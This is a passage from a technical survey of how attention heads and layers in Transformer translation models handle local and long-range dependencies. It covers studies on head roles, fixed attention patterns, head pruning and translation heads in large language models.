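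| Parser trained on annotated trees | 88.22 |

The best head was in the fourth layer of the English-Chinese model. It did very well compared with random trees, as did the best heads of most other layers and models. The right-branching baseline is much harder to beat. It links neighbouring words in a chain without using a model, and gets many links right because English words often depend on a neighbour, as *economic* does on *motive*.

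Only 16 of the 336 heads in the seven models beat this chain, 15 of them by a point or less. Raganato and Tiedemann also looked at some of the trees and found that the high-scoring ones tended to link each word to the next, which captured most compounds and multi-word expressions. They concluded that longer and more complex dependencies are hard to encode.

These results don't support the local-to-distant claim. If the higher layers specialised in long-range grammar, their trees might be better, or at least differ more from a chain, but the best score didn't rise steadily with depth in any of the seven models. In the English-Chinese model, it fell from 38.87 in the fourth layer to 29.73 in the sixth. In the English-Czech model, the best head scored 35.08 in the second layer and 36.02 in the top layer, both about as good as the chain.

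The test doesn't refute the claim either, because it takes the whole tree from a single head. A head that reliably linked verbs to distant subjects but did nothing useful at other words would get a low score. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that some of the lower-scoring trees seemed to capture longer dependencies, such as one between *dress* and *stuffy*. Scoring short and long links separately would have been more informative, since UAS gives the same credit for both.

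### Measuring the attended distance

A direct way to test the claim is to calculate how far away the attended positions are. For position $i$, the mean attended distance is

$$d_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives position $j$. Averaging over the positions in many sentences gives a figure for a head, and averaging over heads gives one for a layer.

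Suppose position 3 puts half its attention weight on position 4 and half on an end-of-sentence token at position 10. The average distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4, although the only ordinary word it attends to is the next one. If the end token is excluded and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the distance is 1. The error from including the end token grows with sentence length. With that token at position 40, the same weights give an uncorrected distance of 19.

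This matters for the comparison of layers because Raganato and Tiedemann saw more attention to the end of the sentence after the first layer. That alone would make attention in the later layers look more long-range, so a measurement that includes attention to the end of the sentence can't establish that the higher layers connect distant words.

Even with the end token excluded, a large mean distance can come from diffuse attention as well as from a sharp link to a distant word. For example, a head that gave equal weight to all ten positions would have a mean distance of 3.1 from position 3. Telling the two cases apart also requires checking how concentrated the weights are.

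*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) measured the distance from each position to the position with the highest attention weight, averaged over the dataset, for every head of a small English-German Transformer with five layers and two heads per layer. Except in a few layers, most heads focused on nearby positions. Both heads in the first encoder layer mostly attended within one or two tokens of the current position.

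Their result fits the part of the claim about the lowest layer. But the measure uses only the highest weight, so in the invented case above it could give a distance of either 1 or 7. They also don't mention excluding the end-of-sentence token. Since Raganato and Tiedemann measured no distances, neither study provides the corrected comparison between layers needed to support the claim.

### Adding a preference for nearby words

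Another approach is to change how far attention reaches and see what happens to the translations. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Localness for Self-Attention Networks*, added a bias towards a local region, in selected layers, and trained the model with it. The attention weights became

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + G\right), \qquad G_{ij} = -\frac{(j-P_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{D_i}{2}$$

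For each position $i$, the model predicts the centre $P_i$ and size $D_i$ of a window, which doesn't have to be centred on $i$. With a window size of 4, $\sigma_i$ is 2, so the bias multiplies the weight of a token two positions from the centre by about 0.61, and that of a token six positions away by about 0.01, before the weights are rescaled. The model can still attend to distant tokens if their scores are high enough to overcome the bias.

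If the lower layers handle local dependencies, the bias should help most there. Yang and colleagues applied it at different encoder depths in a six-layer Chinese-English model and measured BLEU on development data.

| Layers with the bias | BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.59 | – |
| 1 | 23.20 | +0.61 |
| 1–2 | 23.23 | +0.64 |
| 1–3 | 23.29 | +0.70 |
| 1–4 | 23.26 | +0.67 |
| 4–6 | 23.22 | +0.63 |
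| 1–6 | 23.13 | +0.54 |

The table is weak evidence for their conclusion that the lower layers benefit more from local context. In the most direct comparison, between layers 1–3 and layers 4–6, the difference is 0.07 points, and all six versions with the bias lie within 0.16 points of each other. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in training.

The benefit of having the bias somewhere in the encoder is better established. With the bias in the lower three layers, test scores rose by 0.64 points for Chinese-English and 0.47 for English-German. In a larger model, the gains were 0.47 and 0.31. So ordinary self-attention didn't make the best use of nearby words, even though it already favours them slightly because neighbouring positions have similar positional encodings. The bias raised the development score by 0.70 points with eight heads, but by only 0.13 with one. Yang and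 colleagues suggest that a single head loses global information when it concentrates on local context, while several heads can compensate for one another.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the window sizes that the model learned. The windows tended to be wider in higher layers, which they interpreted as lower layers capturing short-range dependencies and higher layers capturing long-range ones. The first layer was an exception, with large windows. They reason that word vectors contain no context yet, so the first layer has to bring it in from the whole sentence.

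This result can be consistent with the very local first-layer attention that You et al. found, because the two studies measured different things. A wide window only means that the bias is weak, and the learned scores can still concentrate nearly all the attention on one neighbouring word. Likewise, wide windows in the higher layers show that the model restricted attention less there, but not where the attention went.

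### Replacing learned attention with fixed patterns

You et al. went further and replaced every self-attention head in the encoder and decoder with a fixed bell curve, centred on the token itself or on one of its neighbours, and trained the model from scratch. A head centred on a given token gives it a weight of 0.40, the tokens on either side 0.24 each, and the next two 0.054 each. These weights are the same for every sentence, so the model can't learn where to direct self-attention.

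In their best configuration, they centred encoder heads on the previous or next token and decoder heads on the previous or current token. They left cross-attention unchanged.

| Training data and direction | Learned self-attention | Fixed self-attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT16 English-German | 30.0 | 30.3 | +0.3 |
| IWSLT16 German-English | 34.4 | 34.8 | +0.4 |
| IWSLT17 English-Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | −0.2 |
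| IWSLT17 Japanese-English | 11.6 | 10.9 | −0.7 |
| WMT16 English-Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | −0.1 |
| WMT16 Romanian-English | 33.1 | 32.8 | −0.3 |
| WMT14 English-German | 26.8 | 26.3 | −0.5 |
| WMT14 English-French | 40.3 | 39.1 | −1.2 |

The two WMT14 datasets are by far the largest, and both show losses, so learned attention may help more when there is enough data to learn it from. Still, most of the changes are small, whereas BLEU fell from 33.0 to 27.0 when You and colleagues removed self-attention entirely from the English-Romanian model. In that model, access to nearby tokens therefore added about six points, and the freedom to attend anywhere added about 0.1.

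Such a restricted model can work partly because information travels further with each layer. In an even simpler version, each head copied the value vector of a single token in the local window. If one encoder head copies from the left and another from the right, a five-layer encoder can combine information from five tokens on each side, although each head reaches only the adjacent token. This version scored 29.8 on IWSLT16 English-German, half a point less than the bell-curve version. Source sentences in that dataset average 28.5 tokens, so most positions never received information from the whole sentence. The decoder could still attend to any source position through cross-attention.

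In ordinary models too, the vector at a neighbouring position may already contain information from distant words, so a high layer can receive long-range information even when it attends to nearby positions.

You et al. suspected that the feed-forward sublayers also make up for part of the lost flexibility, so they trained models without them. In four-layer models, removing these sublayers lowered the ordinary model's score by 1.8 points and the fixed-attention model's by 3.2, which is consistent with the fixed-attention model relying on them more.

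Because these models had fixed heads on both sides, they can't isolate the encoder. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, changed only the encoder. They kept one learned head in every layer and gave the other seven these fixed patterns:

- the current token
- the previous token
- the next token
- the tokens before the previous one, with more weight on closer ones
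- the tokens after the next one, with more weight on closer ones
- the whole sentence, with more weight towards the end
- the whole sentence, with more weight towards the start

In the patterns that cover many tokens, the weights grow with the cube of the position. For the sixth token in a sentence, the head for earlier context covers the first four tokens, with weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64.

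Every encoder layer used the same seven fixed patterns, so the fixed heads did not shift from local to distant attention in higher layers. With 2.9 million training sentences and six encoder and six decoder layers, BLEU fell from 25.02 to 24.63 for English-German and from 30.99 to 30.61 for German-English, but neither drop was statistically significant. With 11.5 million sentences, the losses were 0.23 and 0.60 points. On small datasets, the fixed patterns raised BLEU from 30.86 to 32.95 for German-English and from 26.15 to 29.16 for Vietnamese-English, presumably because such patterns are hard to learn from so little text.

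Raganato and colleagues then switched off one attention pattern at a time in all encoder layers of the trained model. For English-German, the score fell by 3.05 points without the previous-token pattern, 2.08 without the next-token pattern, and 1.42 without the earlier-context pattern. Switching off the current-token pattern, or either of the patterns weighted towards an edge of the sentence, changed the score by no more than 0.3 points. The current-token pattern is probably dispensable because the residual connection already carries that token's vector forward.

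Switching off the learned head in the trained model lowered the score by 0.58 points. But a model trained with that head also replaced by a fixed pattern, which attends only to the last token, scored 24.64, within 0.01 of the model with the learned head. The 0.58-point drop therefore reflects how the trained model had come to use the head, and a model trained without it reached the same quality in other ways.

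With only one decoder layer instead of six, switching off the learned encoder head lowered translation scores by 2.22 points for English-German and 4.05 for German-English. Raganato and colleagues take this to mean that a more powerful decoder can compensate for what the encoder hasn't learned.

These replacement experiments show that an encoder doesn't need local attention in its lower layers and distant attention in its higher layers to reach about the same BLEU score. They don't show whether an ordinary encoder develops that order on its own. BLEU may also miss cases where distance matters, since it only counts matching sequences of up to four words.

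### Reach and long-distance agreement

A model may attend to distant words without handling long-distance grammar any better. Vaswani and colleagues argued that short paths through the network make long-distance dependencies easier to learn. For two tokens 12 positions apart, information takes 12 steps in a recurrent network and one in a self-attention layer. A convolutional network, in which each layer combines a fixed window of neighbouring vectors, needs six layers if the window is three tokens wide.

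In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested this argument on subject-verb agreement in English-German translation, using 35,105 contrastive pairs. Each pair contains a human reference translation and a copy with the verb changed from singular to plural or the reverse. For example, the reference has *Plan verabschiedet wird* ("plan is approved") and the altered copy has the plural *werden*. The model gets the pair right if it gives the reference a higher probability. Because the model doesn't have to produce its own translation, a poor choice elsewhere in the sentence can't affect the result.

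The accuracies below are for pairs in which the subject and verb are more than 10 words apart. BLEU is for the 2014 news test set.

| Model | BLEU | Long-distance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 23.3 | 95.1% |
| Deeper recurrent variant | 24.7 | 96.3% |
| Convolutional | 23.9 | 84.9% |
| Transformer | 26.7 | 97.1% |

The Transformer had the highest accuracy, but its lead over the deeper recurrent model came from distances of 11 and 12 words. At 13 words or more, the recurrent model did as well or better, contrary to the path-length argument.

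The models also differed in ways other than path length. After publication, Tang and colleagues retrained them, giving the recurrent and convolutional models many of the Transformer's other features, such as multiple attention layers and feed-forward sublayers. The recurrent model then reached 96.9%, the Transformer 96.6% and the convolutional model 85.0%. The Transformer still had a higher BLEU score than the recurrent model, 26.1 against 25.6, so its better overall quality evidently came from something other than long-distance agreement. Tang and colleagues found that the Transformer had a clearer advantage in choosing between the meanings of ambiguous words.

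The convolutional results are a more serious problem for the path-length argument, because these models have shorter paths than recurrent ones but did much worse. Part of the reason is their limited reach. Widening the window from three to seven tokens raised accuracy from 84.9% to 91.3%, although BLEU fell from 23.9 to 23.3. But the convolutional model was also worse than the recurrent one at distances well within its reach. To make two words agree, a model must be able to connect them, but it also has to learn to use the connection.

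The number of attention heads also affected long-distance agreement. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) had found a Transformer language model worse than a recurrent one at agreement. Tang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained small translation models with similar settings on about 135,000 sentence pairs. The Transformer's long-distance accuracy was 71.9% with two heads, 73.8% with four and 75.3% with eight, against 77.7% for the recurrent model. The Transformer's BLEU scores hardly changed, at 9.6, 9.5 and 9.4 respectively. Tang and colleagues suggest that nearby words can crowd out distant ones when a model has few heads, while more heads allow it to attend to both.

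*Learning Source Phrase Representations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a Transformer with added representations of whole source phrases. On the same agreement test, this model was more accurate than a larger standard Transformer, especially when the subject and verb were more than 10 tokens apart.

None of these comparisons isolates the encoder. When the decoder scores *wird*, it already has *Plan* in its target prefix, so it can get the subject's number through its own self-attention or from the source through cross-attention. Both studies of fixed attention used the same agreement test, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the decoder contributes. When You and colleagues fixed self-attention in the encoder and decoder, accuracy over all distances fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap widened as the subject and verb got further apart. When Raganato and colleagues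 fixed seven of the eight encoder heads and left a six-layer decoder free to learn, they detected no difference at any distance, even with the remaining encoder head switched off. The two studies used different training data and fixed patterns, but the contrast suggests that much of the long-distance agreement in these models depended on the decoder.

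## What individual attention heads do and how many are needed

Raganato and Tiedemann judged each head by a whole dependency tree. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues instead tested heads on one grammatical relation at a time. They also estimated how much the translations depended on each head, and removed heads to find out how few a model needs.

They trained base-size Transformers, with 48 encoder heads in six layers, to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million WMT sentence pairs for each language. For English-Russian, they also used 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles.

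### Confidence and relevance

A head's confidence is its highest attention weight, averaged over many tokens:

$$\text{conf} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \alpha_{ij}$$

If a head's highest weights at three positions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its confidence is their average, 0.8. Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence token when finding each maximum, so a head doesn't count as confident just because it puts nearly all its attention on that token.

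Confidence depends only on the attention weights, so it can't show whether later layers use what the head passes on. To measure this more directly, Voita and colleagues adapted the relevance propagation of Ding and colleagues to the Transformer. For each generated token, they traced the model's score for its top choice back to the encoder heads. They then normalised the results among the eight heads in each layer and averaged them over a development set. The scores therefore rank heads within a layer, but they can't be used to compare heads in different layers.

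In every layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest, and most of these had high confidence. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

### Neighbours, grammar and rare words

Voita and colleagues noticed three roles in the attention patterns of the relevant heads and set a criterion for each. A head is positional if its highest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was always the previous or next token. These heads also put most of their attention on a single token, with an average highest weight above 0.8 in every language pair.

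To identify syntactic heads, they ran a parser over held-out English sentences and counted how often a head's highest weight at, say, a verb fell on that verb's subject. Many related words usually appear in the same relative position, such as an adjective right before its noun, so a head can score well by attending to that position without responding to grammar. They therefore compared each head with a baseline that always picks the most frequent relative position for the relation, and called a head syntactic if it beat this baseline by at least 10%. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head for each relation in the English-Russian models.

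| Attention from – to | WMT: best head | WMT: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb – subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject – verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb – object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object – verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun – adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective – noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb – adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb – verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

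The evidence is strong for objects, where the best heads are far above the baseline. It is weak for adjectives, since a head that always attended to one fixed position would do nearly as well on the subtitles. The best verb-to-subject head in the WMT model beat the baseline but still missed the subject more than half the time.

That head's counterpart in the subtitle model was right 77% of the time. Voita and colleagues suspect that this has to do with grammatical person. About 53% of the subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in the WMT data, so identifying the subject would be more useful for choosing a Russian verb form. This is plausible, but the subtitle model also had more than twice as much training data and much shorter sentences. Voita and colleagues left a proper analysis for later.

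The unconfident but highly relevant head in the first layer attended to rare words. Every model had such a head in that layer. In subtitle sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most frequent, the head's highest weight fell on the rarest token 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. In the WMT models, the figure for the two rarest was just over 50%. A rare word often indicates what a sentence is about, so making it available at every position might help, but the experiments don't test this.

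### Pruning with gates

The heads without a recognisable role could still be doing something useful that is harder to describe. To find out, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate, a number $g_n$ that multiplies its output:

$$\text{MultiHead} = \sum_{n=1}^{8} g_n\, \text{head}_n W^O_n$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. The gates are the same for all sentences. Ideally, training would minimise the translation loss plus a penalty on the number of nonzero gates, the $L_0$ norm. But this number stays the same when a gate moves from 0.8 to 0.7, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly.

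They got around this by making the gates random during training. For each batch, the program draws every gate from a distribution that extends slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Each gate therefore has some probability of being exactly 0, and this probability changes smoothly as training adjusts the gate's parameters $\phi_n$. The penalty is now on the expected number of open gates:

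$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{n} \bigl(1 - P(g_n = 0 \mid \phi_n)\bigr)$$

Completely closing a head removes a penalty of $\lambda$. So a head stays open, roughly, if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads open.

They started from a fully trained model, added gates to the encoder heads and continued training. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder couldn't learn to compensate for the removed heads. The gates ended up either almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the result was an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads.

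On the English-Russian WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On the subtitles, keeping only four encoder heads lowered it by 0.25. That encoder has six layers, so at least two of them had no heads left and passed no information between positions.

Voita and colleagues repeated the procedure with different values of $\lambda$ to see which roles disappeared first. After the procedure had removed about two thirds of the subtitle model's encoder heads, the remaining 17 still covered all the roles they had identified. The heads with recognisable roles were the last to disappear. When even fewer heads remained, some performed additional roles, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

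This is good evidence that the roles matter for translation, but weaker evidence that any particular head does. The encoder kept learning while the gates closed, so a surviving head may have taken on its role only during pruning. BLEU may also not capture everything that was lost. For example, Tang and colleagues found that models with fewer heads were worse at long-distance agreement.

### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention heads

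In another experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads. The last column below is for models trained from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned model.

| Data | Encoder heads | Cross-attention heads | Decoder self-attention heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 (full model) | – |
| | 14 | 30 | 31 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
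| | 12 | 25 | 21 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 8 | 15 | 13 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| | 5 | 12 | 9 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | 32.4 (full model) | – |
| | 27 | 46 | 31 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 13 | 31 | 17 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 6 | 13 | 9 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Encoder heads were removed first on both datasets. Cross-attention heads were the hardest to remove overall, as one might expect, since the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. Decoder self-attention heads were nearly as hard to remove on the WMT data, where sentences average 24 tokens, but easier to remove on the subtitles, where they average eight.

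After pruning, the decoder's remaining self-attention heads were mainly in the lower layers and its remaining cross-attention heads mainly in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues take this to mean that the lower layers mostly model the target language, while the higher layers use the source sentence.

*Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports a similar imbalance in a model with twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer. Pruning with an $L_0$ penalty reduced the encoder heads from 96 to 22, but kept seven of the eight cross-attention heads and all eight decoder self-attention heads. BLEU fell from 29.2 to 29.0. The decoder presumably needed nearly all its heads because it had only one layer.

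### Removing heads without retraining

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without further training. Their main translation model was a large English-French Transformer with 16 heads per layer and a BLEU score of 36.05. Switching off a single encoder head changed the score significantly for only eight of the 96 heads, and in four of those cases the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU points.

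They then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. For most layers, BLEU fell very little, but it fell by 1.31 points for the first encoder layer, 1.55 for the fifth cross-attention layer and 13.56 for the last cross-attention layer. These figures somewhat understate the losses because the best heads were picked on the test set itself. When they picked the heads on the 2013 news test set and tested on the 2014 one, BLEU fell by 18.89 points for the last cross-attention layer, but half of the layers still showed no significant change.

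To remove heads from the whole model at once, they needed a ranking that didn't require testing every combination. They gave each head a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and measured how steeply the loss changes with the switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Without the absolute value, sentences where a head helps could cancel those where it does harm. Computing the score takes only one forward and one backward pass per example, but the score measures the slope at $\xi_h = 1$, so it only estimates the effect of setting $\xi_h$ to 0.

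Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of this score and could take out about 20% before translation quality dropped noticeably. Beyond that, it fell sharply. When they pruned each type of attention separately, the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only a fifth of its encoder heads, or a fifth of its decoder self-attention heads. Removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads severely degraded translation quality.

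Michel and colleagues' results for the encoder look much worse than the 0.15 points that Voita and colleagues lost after removing a similar share of heads. The two studies used different models and languages, and they also tested different things. Michel and colleagues tested whether a trained model could work without the heads, with no further training, whereas Voita and colleagues' gate experiments tested whether a model could learn to work without them.

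### Why a model can lose heads that it uses

Two heads may both copy the previous token's information to the current position when the next layer needs only one copy. A test that removes one head at a time would then rate both as unimportant, although removing both would break the translation. Adding up the effects of single removals therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing several heads together, and a model may need most of its heads even if almost any one of them can be removed alone.

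Further training lets the remaining heads compensate in another way, by learning to do what the lost ones did. One example is the positional heads that began to track grammar. Another is the fixed-pattern model of Raganato and colleagues, which did about as well when they trained it without its learned encoder heads.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds similar redundancy through a mathematical analysis of a much simplified attention model. If the data contain $F$ hidden features and the model has $H$ heads, about $H - F$ heads can be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. The surplus heads can even add noise. Ordinary softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head that doesn't focus on the relevant token has to put its weight on irrelevant ones. Nobody has a comparable count of the features in a translation task, so the theory doesn't predict how many heads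 a real translation model needs.

### Pruning early in training

In the experiments by Voita and colleagues, training a model from scratch with only a dozen encoder heads worked less well than pruning a larger model to that number, although it would take less compute. On the WMT data, the models trained from scratch scored 0.15 to 0.50 points below pruned models with the same layout. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each pruned model had continued from one that was already fully trained.

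One explanation is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that some parts of a large network happen to start from random values that help them learn, and that the trained network relies mostly on those parts. As an invented example, suppose each head has a 10% chance of starting from values that let it learn a certain role well. With eight heads, the chance that at least one does so is 57%. The other heads are needed only to raise that chance, so they can be removed once training has shown which head learned the role.

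Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, used this idea to prune heads early in training. They trained a model briefly and saved a checkpoint. They then trained a little further, removed the heads with the lowest confidence and reset the remaining weights to the checkpoint. They repeated this until they had removed enough heads, then trained the remaining model to completion.

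For Turkish-English, they started with a Transformer of 144 heads and removed eight per round. Removing 72% of the heads lowered the average BLEU score over three test sets by only 0.1 and made translation about 1.5 times as fast. Removing 78% lowered the score by 0.6. They also pruned a small English-German "student", a model that learns to imitate a larger translator's output. Removing 36 of its 48 encoder heads lowered its score by 0.2.

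To check whether the starting values mattered, Behnke and Heafield trained the pruned student layouts again from new random weights.

| Encoder heads removed | BLEU, pruned early | BLEU, new random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | – |
| 56% | 37.3 | 37.1 |
| 63% | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| 69% | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| 75% | 37.0 | 36.6 |
| 81% | 36.9 | 36.6 |
| 88% | 36.3 | 36.1 |

The pruned models were better every time, which fits the lottery explanation. But the gap is only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and it doesn't keep widening as more heads are removed, contrary to what Behnke and Heafield say. Another of their experiments also suggests that extra heads help only modestly in training. Large English-German Transformers trained from the start with 16, 8, 4 and 2 heads per layer, all of the same size, scored 30.1, 30.4, 29.8 and 29.5.

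Early pruning can work only if heads differ in importance before training is over. Michel and colleagues found such differences in a smaller German-English model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), quality fell in proportion to the number of heads they removed, so no group of heads was clearly dispensable. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the BLEU score. That loss is substantial, but the result shows that the unimportant heads had become distinguishable from the rest.

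When Behnke and Heafield ran the published code of Voita and colleagues on English-German, they got much larger losses than the earlier gate experiments had: 0.3 points with 22% of all heads removed, 2.0 with 53% and 4.3 with 67%. Changing the learning rate and other settings didn't help. The language pair is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a different gate method in *Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (2019) removed 62% of the heads from an English-German Transformer and lost only 0.18 points. The failed rerun suggests that gate pruning can be sensitive to the training setup. Gate pruning also controls the number of surviving heads only indirectly, through the strength of the penalty. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) fixed this by letting the user set the number in advance.

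The studies also conflict on which heads matter. In the Turkish-English model with 72% of its heads removed, 23 of the 40 remaining heads were in the encoder, 10 in cross-attention and 7 in decoder self-attention. The gates had instead removed encoder heads first. The most likely reason is that Behnke and Heafield ranked all heads by confidence. A cross-attention head that divides its weight among several useful source words would get a low score and be removed early, even if the translations depended on it.

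### Heads for particular language pairs

Work on multilingual models supports this suspicion. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, found that confidence was a good guide for pruning encoder heads, but that a measure based on the total attention each source token receives worked better for cross-attention heads.

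They mainly wanted to know whether a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English has separate heads for each language. The model had 96 encoder heads and 48 cross-attention heads. They tested it on sentences available in all five languages with the same English reference, so differences in content couldn't affect the comparison.

Besides scoring the attention weights, they ranked the heads more directly but slowly. They switched off each head in turn, permanently removed the one whose removal lowered BLEU least, and repeated this with the rest. For 96 heads this takes 4,656 evaluations, each with a full translation of the development set. Unlike a test of single heads, this method accounts for compensation between heads, because each head is tested with the earlier ones already removed.

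Kim and colleagues found that the most important heads were largely the same for all five languages. Ranking the heads separately for each language pair did not give significantly better pruning results than using one shared ranking. With either method, about 30% of the heads could be removed without retraining and with little loss of quality. There were a few exceptions to the overlap between languages. Switching off one cross-attention head lowered BLEU by up to 0.5 for the European languages but raised it by 0.03 for Korean, and one encoder head was very important for Korean but unimportant for Spanish.

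Korean differs far more from the other four languages than they do from one another, so a study with more unrelated languages might find more such heads. Because all five pairs have English as the target, the experiment also can't show whether a model that translates into several languages would need different heads for each of them.

### Translation heads in decoder-only models

Large language models that translate usually have no separate encoder and no cross-attention. The source sentence is part of the prompt, and the same self-attention heads process the instructions, the source and the translation so far. A head that connects the translation to the source is therefore one of hundreds of self-attention heads, most of which also serve other tasks.

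The methods also differ. Most studies of these models use activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the target language, then copies a head's output from one run into the other and measures how much the probability of the correct token changes. The other heads stay in place, so finding that 5% of the heads are important doesn't show that the model could translate without the other 95%.

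Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied the translation of single words, mainly in LLaMA2-7B. Their prompts gave an English word and the name of the target language, which the altered prompts replaced with the word "Nothing". They counted a head as crucial if patching it changed the correct word's score by more than 1%. Fewer than 5% of the heads met this threshold, mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from the altered prompts sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to random heads changed it by no more than 2%.

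Translation directions with the same source or target language also shared more than 60% of their crucial heads, and the two directions of one language pair shared more than 70%.

Zhang and colleagues followed Voita and colleagues in sorting the crucial heads by role. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, and indicator heads attend to language names and punctuation such as the colon. The third group, positional heads, has little in common with the encoder's positional heads except the name. Zhang and colleagues first describe them as attending to neighbouring tokens, but later as spreading attention evenly over the prompt. The list has no syntactic heads, as expected when the input is a single word.

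In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) extended patching to whole sentences, in 20 directions between English and ten other languages. They used models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and separated writing in the right language from keeping the meaning. The normal prompt contained five example translations and no instructions. They replaced these translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages to remove the information about the target language, or with unrelated sentences in the right language to remove the correspondence in meaning.

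Most token positions in a sentence are poor places to measure the effect. Once the translation has begun in French, for instance, the target prefix already reveals the language. They therefore compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts at every position and patched where the probabilities differed most.

Only five to ten heads, reportedly under 1% of the total, had a markedly larger effect than the rest, and these were much the same in all translation directions. The heads for language and for meaning were mostly different, though they overlapped more than expected by chance. Among the top 5% for each, the overlap was 0.13 (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one). If each list had 50 heads out of 1,000, they would share 11 or 12, compared with two or three by chance.

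Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether these heads could make the model translate without an instruction. They gave the model a source sentence and, while it wrote, added the heads' average outputs from normal translation prompts. With about 1% of the heads from each group, the translations were about as good as with an explicit instruction. When they switched off the language heads, the model could no longer write in the correct language.

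The steering result is strong evidence that these heads carry the instruction to translate and the target language. It doesn't show that 1% of the heads can translate on their own, because the rest of the network was still processing the source sentence and selecting the words of the translation. In an encoder-decoder translator, no head needs this function, at least for identifying the task, because the model only translates.

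If a language model uses general abilities to translate, some of its translation heads should matter for other tasks too. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They hypothesize that such models convert the source text into features that aren't specific to any one language or task, then write the translation from those features.

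They kept a correct translation fixed, swapped the source sentence for an unrelated one, and estimated how much each head contributed to the resulting change in the translation's probability. They did this for all 56 translation directions among eight languages. To save time, they used gradients to approximate the effect of patching, and they measured it only at the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed heads that act at earlier tokens.

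Several heads were among the top 20 in all 56 translation directions, and nearly always pushed the probability the same way. The multilingual encoder-decoder also had shared heads, but here the target language varied too. BLEU scores also suggest that mechanisms are largely shared. The sum of one number for each source language and one for each target language accounted for 93% of the variation in scores between language pairs in Llama and 88% in Aya, which leaves little for pair-specific mechanisms to explain.

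For each target language, Brinton and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation with their averages. BLEU fell in all eight languages, by about twice as much as when they did the same to random heads from the same layers. This contrast is much smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues found. Whole sentences probably depend on more heads than single words do, and drawing the random heads from the same layers is a stricter comparison.

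The same ten heads also mattered outside translation. Removing them made the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions in a single language, again by more than removing random heads did. The effect was smaller on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

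## What each layer's representations contain

Besides studying single heads, researchers have examined what the tokens' vectors contain after each layer, mostly with probes.

### How a probe works

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher trains a translation model and freezes its weights. The researcher then runs the model on sentences tagged with parts of speech and saves each word's vector from one layer. The probe learns to predict a word's tag from its vector, and its accuracy on new sentences is the layer's score. The probe usually receives only the vector of the word it is tagging, so any information it uses about the surrounding words must already be in that vector.

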